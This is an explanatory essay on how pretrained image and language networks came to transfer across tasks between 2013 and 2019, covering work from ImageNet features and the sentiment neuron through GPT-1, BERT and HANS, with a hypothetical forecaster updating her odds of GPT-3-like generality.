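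Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had frozen features that worked better on other tasks, but only when all 16 networks were trained in the same way. Among the downloadable versions, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Some had been trained with techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made the features much worse for other tasks. A forecaster who followed the ImageNet record could therefore have misjudged which networks were the most general.

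Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and task, but sometimes by very little. With the best network, pretraining raised accuracy on car models from 92.7 to 93.3 percent and on aircraft from 88.8 to 89.0. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than the car collection does, but it labels them by only 10 types, such as sports cars, while the car task has 196 makes and models. These broad labels seem to have limited what the network learned from the pictures, because it could sort cars into 10 types without learning the details that separate one model from another.

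He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, asked whether pretraining was necessary at all. Girshick had led the detection work five years earlier. They trained detectors on different numbers of pictures from COCO, which is larger than Pascal and has about seven labelled objects per picture.

| Training pictures from COCO | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
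|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With training sets as small as 10,000 pictures, networks that began with random weights did as well as pretrained ones. They needed longer training because they had to learn to detect edges and textures, which the pretrained networks had already learned. With a short training schedule on the full dataset, networks trained from scratch scored 36.8, compared with 40.3 for pretrained ones, which may be why people had believed pretraining was essential. With fewer than 10,000 pictures, the networks trained from scratch did much worse than the pretrained ones. On Pascal, which has fewer labelled objects per picture, they scored 77.6 against 82.7 and never caught up.

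Medical images are less like the photographs in ImageNet. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, using about 250,000 photographs of the back of the eye. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a diseased eye higher than a healthy one. A standard large network reached 96.4 percent when trained from scratch and 96.7 percent with ImageNet pretraining. A network about a twentieth the size reached 95.8 percent with or without pretraining. On chest x-rays, pretraining helped with some conditions and slightly hurt with others.

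With only 5,000 eye photographs, pretraining raised the large network's score from 92.2 to 94.6. But a smaller network reached 93.6 from scratch, so much of the benefit came from compensating for a network that was too big for the data. Raghu and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit depended on the learned features and how much on the scale of the weights. They gave the large network random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones, which kept the scale but removed everything the network had learned. With 10,000 photographs, the network scored 93.3 starting from ordinary random weights, 94.4 from the rescaled random weights and 94.8 from the pretrained weights. Nearly three quarters of the gain from pretraining therefore did not involve reusing any features. The reuse that did occur was mainly in the lowest layers. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?*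 (2024) describes the later evidence in medicine as inconsistent too, particularly for grey-scale images.

### Whether the limits weaken the sign

Later results mostly limit the scope of the 2013 and 2014 findings. Those experiments were about tasks with few labels, where the later work agrees with them. Kornblith and colleagues found that pretraining helped substantially on every collection when examples were scarce, and the same was true on COCO with 1,000 pictures. A general system is most valuable when labels are scarce, because nobody needs one for a task that already has 100,000 labelled examples and its own network. Even He and colleagues, who did most to weaken the case for ImageNet pretraining, thought universal representations were worth pursuing.

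The later results weaken the more ambitious claim that a network trained on ImageNet had learned to see in some general sense. The car and eye experiments fit a more modest account, in which the network learned edges and textures that are useful for almost any image task, plus whatever it needed to assign its 1,000 labels. A careful reader could have suspected this by the end of 2014. Yosinski and colleagues had measured how much performance dropped when features were transferred between distant tasks. They had also remarked, four years before the experiments on COCO, that a very large dataset would leave little need for transfer.

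The results also had a narrow interpretation that no control experiment could rule out, because every task was a form of recognition in images, mainly ordinary photographs. Nothing in the results suggested that the network could answer a question about a picture or predict what would happen next in it. Apart from retrieval, each new task also needed its own labelled examples. The botanist needed fewer photographs than before, but she still had to label them by species.

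The image results were a weaker sign of general ability than they looked, because the pretraining itself needed labels, unlike the training of word vectors. In 2013, learning from unlabelled pictures had brought only modest success on large collections, according to Donahue and colleagues, and the networks that transferred well all depended on ImageNet's years of human labelling. Adding more pictures of the same kind also seemed to help detection only a little. Kaiming He and colleagues cite work that pretrained on an Instagram collection 3,000 times the size of ImageNet and gained about 1.5 points on COCO.

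These image results should therefore have raised our forecaster's estimate only slightly, from 14 percent after the word vectors to about 18 percent. She might have put the chance of the results at 80 percent if something like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and at 60 percent if it wasn't, since better recognition of photographs was likely in either case. She would have had better grounds for a narrower forecast, that researchers would soon stop designing measurements by hand for each new image task.

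Pretraining later turned out not to need labels. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from right answers that come from the pictures themselves, much as a language model learns from the next word. *Do we still need ImageNet pre-training in remote sensing scene classification?* (2021) compared pretraining with and without ImageNet's labels for classifying aerial pictures, and found that self-supervised pretraining did as well or better. Adding a second round of pretraining on aerial pictures gave the best results, so it still mattered how closely the pretraining pictures resembled those in the task.

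## The sentiment neuron, 2017

Word vectors gave each word a fixed list of numbers, but they could not represent a whole sentence or review. In 2015 several researchers tried to get such representations by training recurrent networks on unlabelled text. These networks read a text in order and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They found one unit that tracked the position within a line, and others that switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. One unit kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training method could directly detect links only between characters up to 100 places apart.

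In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) tried to build a representation that would work for any sentence. They trained a network on sentences from 11,038 books to produce the sentences before and after each one. They then fixed its weights and tested its representations on eight tasks, using simple linear models. The results were respectable on all eight, but on film reviews the network scored 76.5 percent, compared with 79.4 for a simple method based on word counts and 83.1 for the best network trained on the task. The researchers concluded that for sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), tuning a representation on a small labelled dataset would probably beat learning a generic one from far more text.

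Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained a recurrent network and then fine-tuned all of it. In one version the network learned to predict the next word, and in the other it learned to reproduce its input text. Learning to reproduce 7.9 million Amazon film reviews raised accuracy on short film reviews from 79.7 to 83.3 percent. Without the extra reviews, learning to reproduce text made no difference on this test, and learning to predict the next word lowered accuracy to 78.3 percent. A reader in 2015 had little reason to expect that next-word prediction would prove the better method.

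### Predicting reviews one byte at a time

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suggested why skip-thought vectors had done badly on sentiment. Novels have little in common with reviews of consumer goods, and the networks may have been too small to keep the details that matter. The team, at OpenAI, therefore chose a training text that resembled the tests. It contained 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, or 38 billion bytes. (A byte is one character in ordinary English text.)

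Their network had a single layer of 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte. It was a type of LSTM, or long short-term memory network, the design that Karpathy and colleagues had studied most closely. Each unit in a standard LSTM has a memory, which it updates at every step:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × new content

The network computes "keep" and "write", two values between 0 and 1, from the latest byte and its own previous state. A unit whose "keep" value stays close to 1 can hold a number for hundreds of bytes. Radford and colleagues used a variant that learned faster.

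Training took a month on four graphics cards, and the network went through the reviews once. By the end, its average error was 1.12 bits per byte, about the uncertainty of guessing between two equally likely characters for each one.

To represent a new review, the team set the network's 4,096 memories to zero, ran the network over the review, recorded the memories after the last byte and rescaled them to lie between −1 and 1. They then trained a linear classifier on these numbers using labelled reviews, as the botanist did with her flowers.

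### How a penalty exposed one unit

A classifier with 4,096 weights and only a few labelled reviews can easily pick out units that match the labels by accident. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which means that training minimizes

error on the labelled reviews + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where the *w*s are the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The common alternative, L2, adds up the squares of the weights instead. With λ at 1, a weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the L1 penalty but only 0.0001 to the L2 penalty. L2 therefore tends to leave thousands of tiny weights in place, while L1 sets a weight to exactly zero unless its unit reduces the error by enough to justify the cost.

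The team chose L1 because it worked better with few labels. They noticed that the classifier was using surprisingly few units, and that one of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. When they tested this unit on reviews from the film website IMDB, its final values fell into two clear groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this one value classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 values. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post announcing the result, described the team as very surprised. The network had learned the unit without labels, although the team needed labels to find it and choose the cut-off.

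The full representation also set a record on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. It got 91.8 percent right, against 90.2 percent for the previous best, a combination of 30 networks. The Treebank also labels the phrases inside each sentence, about 77,000 labels in all, but Radford and colleagues used only the 6,920 labels for whole sentences.

According to OpenAI, its classifier matched a well-known neural network from 2014 with only 11 labelled sentences. With 232, it matched the combination of 30 models. Those earlier systems had each trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences but not on the Amazon reviews, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how many labels the unlabelled reviews could replace.

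The network could also write reviews by choosing a byte from its predictions, adding it to the text and predicting again. When the team held the sentiment unit at 1, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it produced lines like "A waste of time and money", although some of the negative reviews contained a cheerful sentence. This is better evidence that the network used the unit than the accuracy scores are.

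### Where the representation failed

Radford and colleagues also tried the representation on tasks that had less to do with reviews.

| Task | Network trained on Amazon reviews | Skip-thought vectors | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 86.9 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Sentiment of product-review sentences | 91.4 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| Whether a sentence is subjective | 94.6 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
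| Whether an opinion is positive or negative | 88.5 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 75.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| How related two sentences are | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.868 |

The last row gives the correlation with human ratings, and the others give the percentage correct. For skip-thought vectors, the table shows the better score where the team listed two versions.

The network was clearly best only on the two collections of reviews. The fourth row is the most worrying result for generality. That task also involves telling positive from negative, but its phrases don't come from product or film reviews, and the network did slightly worse than one trained on books. It did much worse at judging how related two sentences are. That test uses descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which are unlike product reviews.

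More labels did not help much either. The team had 598,000 labelled Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten examples, and using ten thousand times as many added only a little over one percentage point. With all the data, accuracy was 95.22 percent, while a linear classifier using counts of words and short phrases reached 95.64. Radford and colleagues thought that Amazon reviews had taught the network little about hospitality, atmosphere and other things that matter in a restaurant review. The labels could not make up for this because they trained only a linear classifier on top of the network, which stayed fixed.

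The network was also weak on long texts because it seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences. On IMDB, where reviews average 241 words, its error rate was 7.12 percent, barely lower than the 7.24 percent Dai and Le had reached two years earlier. Another method had already reached 5.91 percent. The weakness came partly from the network's design. In December 2017, OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* described a much wider network that left out most of the possible connections, so it had about as many weights as an ordinary one. This network cut the IMDB error rate to 5.01 percent, a new record.

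The sentiment unit was also less special than it first appeared. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed it and found that a classifier did only marginally worse, and sometimes better. A classifier given 100 random units did better than one given the sentiment unit alone. The paper also confirmed that the final state was particularly sensitive to the end of a text. Classifiers probably did well without the sentiment unit because many other units carried some information about sentiment, though that unit carried an unusually large share. This undermines the idea that the network kept sentiment in a single place. It matters less for generality, because a classifier can use the information whether it is in one unit or a hundred.

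### Why predicting reviews teaches sentiment

If a review begins "I had to send it back twice, and the replacement was", the next word is more likely to be "broken" than "lovely". A network that tracks whether the customer is happy will predict the rest of the review better, so training pushes it to learn to do this. Radford and colleagues gave this explanation, and they saw the sentiment unit as a scaled-up version of the units for quotation marks and line length that Karpathy and colleagues had found.

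The result may show only that a network trained on 82 million reviews becomes good at reviews. Sentiment is one of the most useful things to know about a review, and the team picked the training text because it resembled the tests. They also wrote that the product-review test almost certainly overlapped with the training text. This overlap matters less than it would for a question-and-answer test, because the network trained without the sentiment labels. It also can't explain the record on the Treebank, whose sentences came from a different website.

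In its post, OpenAI claimed much more broadly that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. It suggested also looking for the effect in networks that predict the next frame of a video. The explanation for sentiment gives the claim some support, since nothing in it is specific to reviews. If a network learns whatever helps it predict, it should learn more varied things from more varied text, such as how to tell which language a page is in or which character in a story is speaking.

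The main question is whether one network can learn thousands of such things at once. Sentiment helps with prediction in almost every review, but knowing how to add three-digit numbers helps on very few web pages. A network with limited capacity might use all of it on common patterns and never learn the rare ones. The 2017 experiment could not settle this, because it used one kind of text and reported sentiment results for only one size of network. Radford and colleagues recommended training on a wider mix of text, and they thought a larger network might help with the plateau on Yelp.

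### Sentiment and emotion in later models

Later research has supported the wider claim, at least for sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models trained on general text instead of reviews, and found that sentiment mostly corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal numbers, spread over many units. Radford and colleagues had suspected that an LSTM might tend to put a concept in one unit because it updates each unit's memory separately, a design that GPT-2 and Pythia don't share.

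Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction using only thirty positive and thirty negative English adjectives, and it also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. When they removed the direction from a model, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying Treebank sentences without any examples. Removing it only at the commas accounted for nearly half of that loss, which suggests that the model stores a summary of each clause at the punctuation. In 2017, OpenAI had similarly noticed that the sentiment unit often changed sharply at the end of a sentence, even if the last words were neutral. The direction did not fully explain the model's answers, though. Swapping its value in a single layer between positive and negative phrases from real reviews reversed the answer only about half the time.

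Current models also represent particular emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, averaged its internal activations over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were, and their positions on this scale correlated with human ratings of the same emotions at 0.81.

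These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the dose. The direction for "terrified" was more active in the model's later layers when the dose was dangerous. Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how strongly the directions influence the model's choices. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo rating. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. The researchers suggest that such directions exist because representing a customer's frustration makes it easier for a model to predict what the customer will write, which is much the same explanation as the one given in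 2017.

The finding holds for other languages and for small models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotion directions were consistent across datasets and languages, and that steering with them still worked in Hindi, the weakest language tested. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion directions that affected the output of models with as few as 124 million parameters. The 2017 network was nearly that big, with about one parameter for each review in its training text.

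### What a reader could conclude in April 2017

Our forecaster had none of this later evidence. If she had read only OpenAI's headline results, she might have judged them 60 percent likely if something like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and 20 percent likely if it wasn't. That would have raised her estimate from 18 percent to about 40 percent.

The tables in the paper should have made her more cautious. She could easily have seen a network do very well on reviews and poorly on most other text even if generality was not on the way. If she raised the second probability from 20 percent to 35, her estimate would be about 27 percent, still a bigger increase than she got from the word vectors or the image features. Those had shown that a representation could be reused, but here a network had learned a concept from raw text, without the labels people would otherwise have had to provide, and had learned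 it well enough to beat systems built for the task. To raise her estimate much further, she would have needed to see a network pretrained on unlabelled text do equally well on several tasks that had little to do with sentiment.

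## One pretrained network in place of many designs, 2018

In April 2018, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) provided the kind of test our forecaster needed by combining nine existing English tasks into one score. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, another whether a film review is positive, and others whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 labelled examples, with small ones included to favour systems that carry knowledge over from other tasks. The team noted that most programs for understanding anything longer than a word were still designed for a single task. They tried the methods of the day and concluded that none could solve GLUE.

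### ELMo and ULMFiT

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, gave each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They called their method ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models. They pretrained two LSTMs on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word. Each word in a sentence then has three sets of numbers, one from the input layer and one from each of two LSTM layers. The lower LSTM layer was better for telling nouns from verbs, and the upper one for telling apart the meanings of a word, so each task gets its own mixture:

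vector for a word = γ × (s₀ × input layer + s₁ × lower layer + s₂ × upper layer)

The three *s* weights add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Training on the task's labels sets all four values, while the language model stays frozen.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo's vectors to six existing systems, and all six improved enough to set records. The F1 score for answering questions about a passage rose from 81.1 to 85.8, and the score for labeling semantic roles rose from 81.4 to 84.6. A semantic-role system trained with ELMo on 1 percent of the labels did about as well as one trained without ELMo on 10 percent. But ELMo only supplied better inputs. Researchers still designed a separate network for each task and trained it from scratch.

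Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, reused the whole pretrained network instead. Image researchers had done this for years, but most language researchers thought it didn't help. Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, starts with a three-layer LSTM that has learned to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. It then trains the network further on the task's text, without labels. Finally, it adds two small layers and trains on the labels. Because careless fine-tuning can erase what the network learned in pretraining, they trained only the top layer at first, then unfroze the others one at a time. They also made each layer learn 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it.

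The same network set records on six collections of text and cut the error rate by 18 to 24 percent on three of them. Its error on IMDB reviews was 4.6 percent, compared with 5.01 percent for OpenAI's wide network of December 2017. With 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. Pretraining nearly halved the error in sorting questions by type, with 5,500 labelled examples, but barely changed it in sorting news by topic, with 120,000. But all six tasks involved sorting texts into categories, and Howard and Ruder thought entailment and question answering might need new methods.

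### How GPT-1 turned every task into one sequence

GPT-1, also from 2018, handled those tasks with one network. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the sentiment neuron, helped build it. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it to predict the next word piece in more than 7,000 unpublished books, including romance and fantasy novels (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). Unlike the Amazon reviews used in 2017, these books did not particularly resemble the text in the tests.

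The network was a Transformer with 12 layers. Each layer updates the numbers that represent a word piece by mixing in the numbers for earlier pieces, using weights it computes from the text. Information from a name can therefore pass directly to a pronoun 300 places later, whereas an LSTM has to carry it forward through every step in between.

In entailment, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Many specialist networks processed the two sentences separately and then compared the results. GPT-1 was pretrained only on continuous text, so Radford and colleagues joined the pair into one sequence. For example, the sequence might contain a start marker, "A girl is reading a novel on the train", a separator, "A girl is reading" and an end marker. The network processes this like any other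 text. A new output layer takes the 768 numbers the network produces at the end marker and computes a weighted sum for each of the three labels. Apart from the numbers that represent the markers, this adds about 2,300 weights to a network of roughly 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including the pretrained ones.

Other tasks needed only a different arrangement of the words. For a multiple-choice question, the team joined the passage and question to each possible answer in turn and compared the scores. To judge whether two sentences were similar, they ran the pair through the network in both orders and added the results.

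GPT-1 had the best results on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 59.0 percent on school reading exams, compared with 53.3 percent for the best earlier system, and chose the right ending for a story 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent. Its largest shortfall was on a small entailment dataset with 2,490 training examples, where it scored 56.0 percent and an earlier system had scored 61.7 percent.

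### Why the ablations were better evidence

The nine records alone were weak evidence that pretraining helped, because a better architecture or more careful tuning could also have produced them. Radford and colleagues tested pretraining's effect with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. The scores below mix percentages, F1 scores and correlations, all scaled so that 100 is perfect.

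| Task | GPT-1 | Without pretraining | LSTM instead of Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| Whether two news sentences mean the same | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| How similar two sentences are | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| Entailment (large collection) | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
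| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 |
| Entailment (small collection) | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Average | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 |

Both columns use the same architecture and labels, so architecture can't explain the difference between them. Pretraining on novels helped with all eight tasks, although two of them account for about two thirds of the fall in the average score without pretraining. That fall is also a poor measure of how far GPT-1 advanced the field, because a large network trained only on a few thousand labels is a weak baseline, as it was with the eye photographs. GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, only about 4 points above the best earlier system, which scored 68.9.

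The LSTM in the last column, which had the same pretraining, averaged 9 points more than the Transformer without pretraining, so the benefit of pretraining didn't depend on using a Transformer. The comparison is weaker evidence of how much the Transformer itself contributed, because the LSTM had a single layer and the Transformer had 12.

Radford and colleagues also varied how many of the pretrained layers they kept for fine-tuning. Each additional layer helped, and keeping all of them improved accuracy on the large entailment collection by up to 9 percent. Every layer evidently held useful information, because nearly all the benefit should have come from the lowest layer if pretraining had only produced better word vectors. Early tests of the model without fine-tuning supported the same conclusion.

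Our forecaster had reached 27 percent after the sentiment neuron. She might have thought GPT-1's records 80 percent likely if something like GPT-3 was coming by 2020 and 60 percent likely if it wasn't, which would raise her estimate to 33 percent. The ablations made the rival explanations less plausible. If they lowered the 60 percent to 45, her estimate would be about 40 percent instead.

### BERT and the effect of size

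GPT-1 used only the words to the left of each position. In "She walked to the bank and sat down to fish", the words that show what "bank" means come after it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) pretrained a Transformer to use the words on both sides. They picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random and trained the network to recover the originals. Blanks would never appear in the actual tasks, so they replaced only 80 percent of the chosen pieces with blanks, replaced 10 percent with random pieces and left 10 percent unchanged. The network also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia.

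Each task again needed only one new output layer. For questions about a passage, this layer scored every word piece as a possible start or end of the answer. BERT set records on 11 tasks and scored 80.5 on GLUE. Using the context on both sides of a word helped most with finding answers in a passage. Devlin and colleagues trained a version of the same size on the same text, but only from left to right. Its F1 score on that task was 77.8, compared with 87.9 for a matching version that used both sides. On the large entailment collection, the difference was less than 2 points.

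A less famous experiment in the paper was more useful for forecasting. The team pretrained BERT in several sizes and fine-tuned each on several tasks, one of which had only 3,600 labelled pairs of sentences. Accuracy on that task rose from 79.8 percent with three layers to 87.8 percent with 24. Large networks usually overfit when labels are scarce, and earlier attempts to enlarge pretrained language models had given mixed results, but larger versions of BERT did better on every task the team tried. Anyone who could afford more computing could therefore improve results on many tasks at once by pretraining a larger network.

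BERT mostly confirmed what GPT-1 had already shown, so the forecaster should have counted only what was new as further evidence. If she thought BERT's results were 75 percent likely if general ability was coming and 60 percent likely if it was not, her estimate of the chance that it was coming would rise from 40 to about 45 percent.

### The "ImageNet moment"

Scores on GLUE rose much faster than its creators had expected. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists a score of 66.5 for a system based on ELMo. By early July 2019, less than 15 months after GLUE appeared, a newer pretrained model had reached 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Accuracy had also reached 86.3 percent on the small entailment collection where GPT-1 had failed. But the best models still trailed people on GLUE's hand-written set of sentence pairs, which tests particular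 points of logic and grammar, such as double negatives. The models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 1.

Sebastian Ruder, co-creator of ULMFiT, argued in July 2018 that language processing had reached the point image recognition reached when researchers began reusing networks trained on ImageNet. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, published in The Gradient, he compared using word vectors to reusing only the part of an image network that detects edges. He thought it very likely that within a year people would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. His evidence was ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1, as BERT came out three months later.

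The forecast was good, but an ImageNet moment is not the same as generality, because image researchers still needed labels for each new task. Ruder expected a single model to be poorly equipped for some tasks, and thought most common sense would be hard to learn from text alone. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of language, which is that its pretraining needed no labels and so could be expanded much further.

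### Labels and shortcuts

None of the four models could do many tasks at once. BERT needed a separately fine-tuned copy for each of its 11 tasks, each with its own labels, and a copy trained for entailment could not answer questions about a passage. The email company would have had a better spam filter with fewer labelled messages, but would still have needed someone to label them.

Some of the high scores were also misleading. In the girl-on-the-train example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a program could get it right by answering "entailment" whenever this happens. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 examples in the large entailment collection where this shortcut works and only 261 where it fails. They built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the shortcut and two narrower versions of it give the wrong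 answer half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

BERT got about 84 percent of the ordinary entailment test right. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing when it didn't. When one sentence swapped the other's subject and object, BERT got none right. Workers recruited online got 76 percent of HANS right, with about the same accuracy whether or not the shortcut worked, and linguists got 97 percent.

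McCoy and colleagues thought the failure came mostly from the labels, since other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. They added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8 percent, and BERT then did very well on HANS without doing worse on the ordinary test. It also improved on a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Some of the learning was still shallow. When they left out the passive sentences where "entailment" was correct but kept those where it was wrong, BERT got every sentence of the omitted kind wrong.

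The forecaster could reasonably have kept her estimate at about 45 percent after reading this in February 2019. The shortcut made BERT's entailment score less impressive, but GPT-1's ablations covered several other tasks. BERT also did less badly overall on HANS than three networks without such pretraining. If pretraining had only made networks better at finding shortcuts, she would have expected BERT to do worse than them.

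Later models largely overcame the simplest version of this problem. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports scores of 98 to 99 percent on the word-overlap part of HANS for two newer models fine-tuned on ordinary entailment data. Size alone may not explain the improvement. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites research in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did about equally well on HANS after fine-tuning on the same entailment dataset. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still used HANS to test a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the weakness.

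## Language models doing tasks without training for them, 2015 to 2019

BERT and the other pretrained networks of 2018 needed labelled examples of each task. Since 2015, a few researchers had been testing what a network could do without any such examples. The networks' scores were mostly low, but they bear more directly on generality, because GPT-3 did its tasks without fine-tuning.

### A chatbot trained on film subtitles

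In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Vinyals and Le trained a recurrent network at Google on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The network learned to read one sentence and produce the next. Subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so they treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it. Earlier chatbots depended on hand-written rules and often covered a single subject, such as booking airline tickets. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) describes Vinyals and Le's chatbot as the first that researchers could train from start to finish without hand-made features.

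Nobody had trained the network to answer factual questions, but it sometimes got them right. It said correctly that a cat has four legs, but also that a spider has three and a centipede eight. It added two and two correctly but answered seventy-two when asked for ten minus two. It also contradicted itself, saying it was a lawyer when the researchers asked about its job and a doctor when they asked what it did. The researchers had four people compare its answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular rule-based chatbot. At least three of the four preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60.

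A forecaster could not have concluded much from this. Vinyals and Le picked the sample questions themselves and gave no score for factual accuracy. Several questions needed only a yes or no, which is easy to get right by luck. But they reported that most of the questions were not in the training text, so the network was not simply looking up replies. It had evidently picked up some facts while learning to predict dialogue, but nobody could tell how many.

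### Translation between languages never paired in training

Most translation networks in 2016 handled one pair of languages in one direction, and the multilingual systems that existed used a separate part of the network for each language. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several pairs and changed only the data. They added a marker to the start of each input sentence to name the target language, so the choice of task became part of the input.

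Researchers trained one network to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish. They then gave it Portuguese sentences with the marker that requests Spanish output, a combination absent from its training. The network scored 21.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that is higher when a translation shares more words and short phrases with a human one, although this was not initially expected to work at all. A network that had also learned the two reverse directions scored 24.8. Translating into English and then into Spanish with two ordinary networks scored 30.9, and a network trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish scored 31.5.

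The method did worse with unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese it scored 9.1, half of what the route through English achieved.

Johnson and colleagues asked whether the network had developed a representation of meaning that all its languages shared. A network for English, Japanese and Korean produced similar internal numbers for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. But in the network that translated Portuguese to Spanish, the internal numbers for many of the new translations fell in a separate region, and those translations tended to be worse.

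The network had already learned to read Portuguese and write Spanish from large collections of human translations. Only the combination was new, which is a much smaller step than doing an unfamiliar kind of task. The experiments were more informative about whether one network can hold many skills, a question the sentiment neuron had left open. A single network covering 12 translation directions scored on average 5.6 percent lower than 12 separate networks with 12 times as many parameters in total. Making the single network two and a half times as large narrowed the gap to 2.5 percent.

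### Choosing the more probable sentence

The Winograd test has 273 pronoun puzzles, such as working out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." People see at once that "it" is the trophy, and would be the suitcase if the last word were "small." The test's designers meant it to resist grammatical rules and simple word statistics. By early 2018, the best system, which combined three databases of facts with a network trained on labelled examples, got 52.8 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

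Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used language models with no training on such questions. They replaced "it" with each candidate and asked which version the model found more probable. A language model gives a probability for every next word, so the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a model gives these values for "is", "too" and "big":

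after "because the trophy": 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006

after "because the suitcase": 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0015

The first is four times as large, so the program answers "the trophy".

This score leaves out the probability of the candidate itself, which matters because "trophy" is a rare word. If the model gave "trophy" a probability of 0.001 and "suitcase" 0.01, including those numbers would change the products to 0.000006 and 0.000015, and the program would wrongly choose the suitcase. Trinh and Le found many errors of this kind. For one of their models, scoring only the words after the candidate corrected 64 of 102 wrong answers.

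Ten recurrent networks voting together, trained on sources such as news and old books, scored 61.5 percent. The team then built a new training set from the web pages that shared the most words and phrases with the test questions. A single network trained on these pages scored 62.6 percent, and adding four such networks to the original ten raised the score to 63.7 percent.

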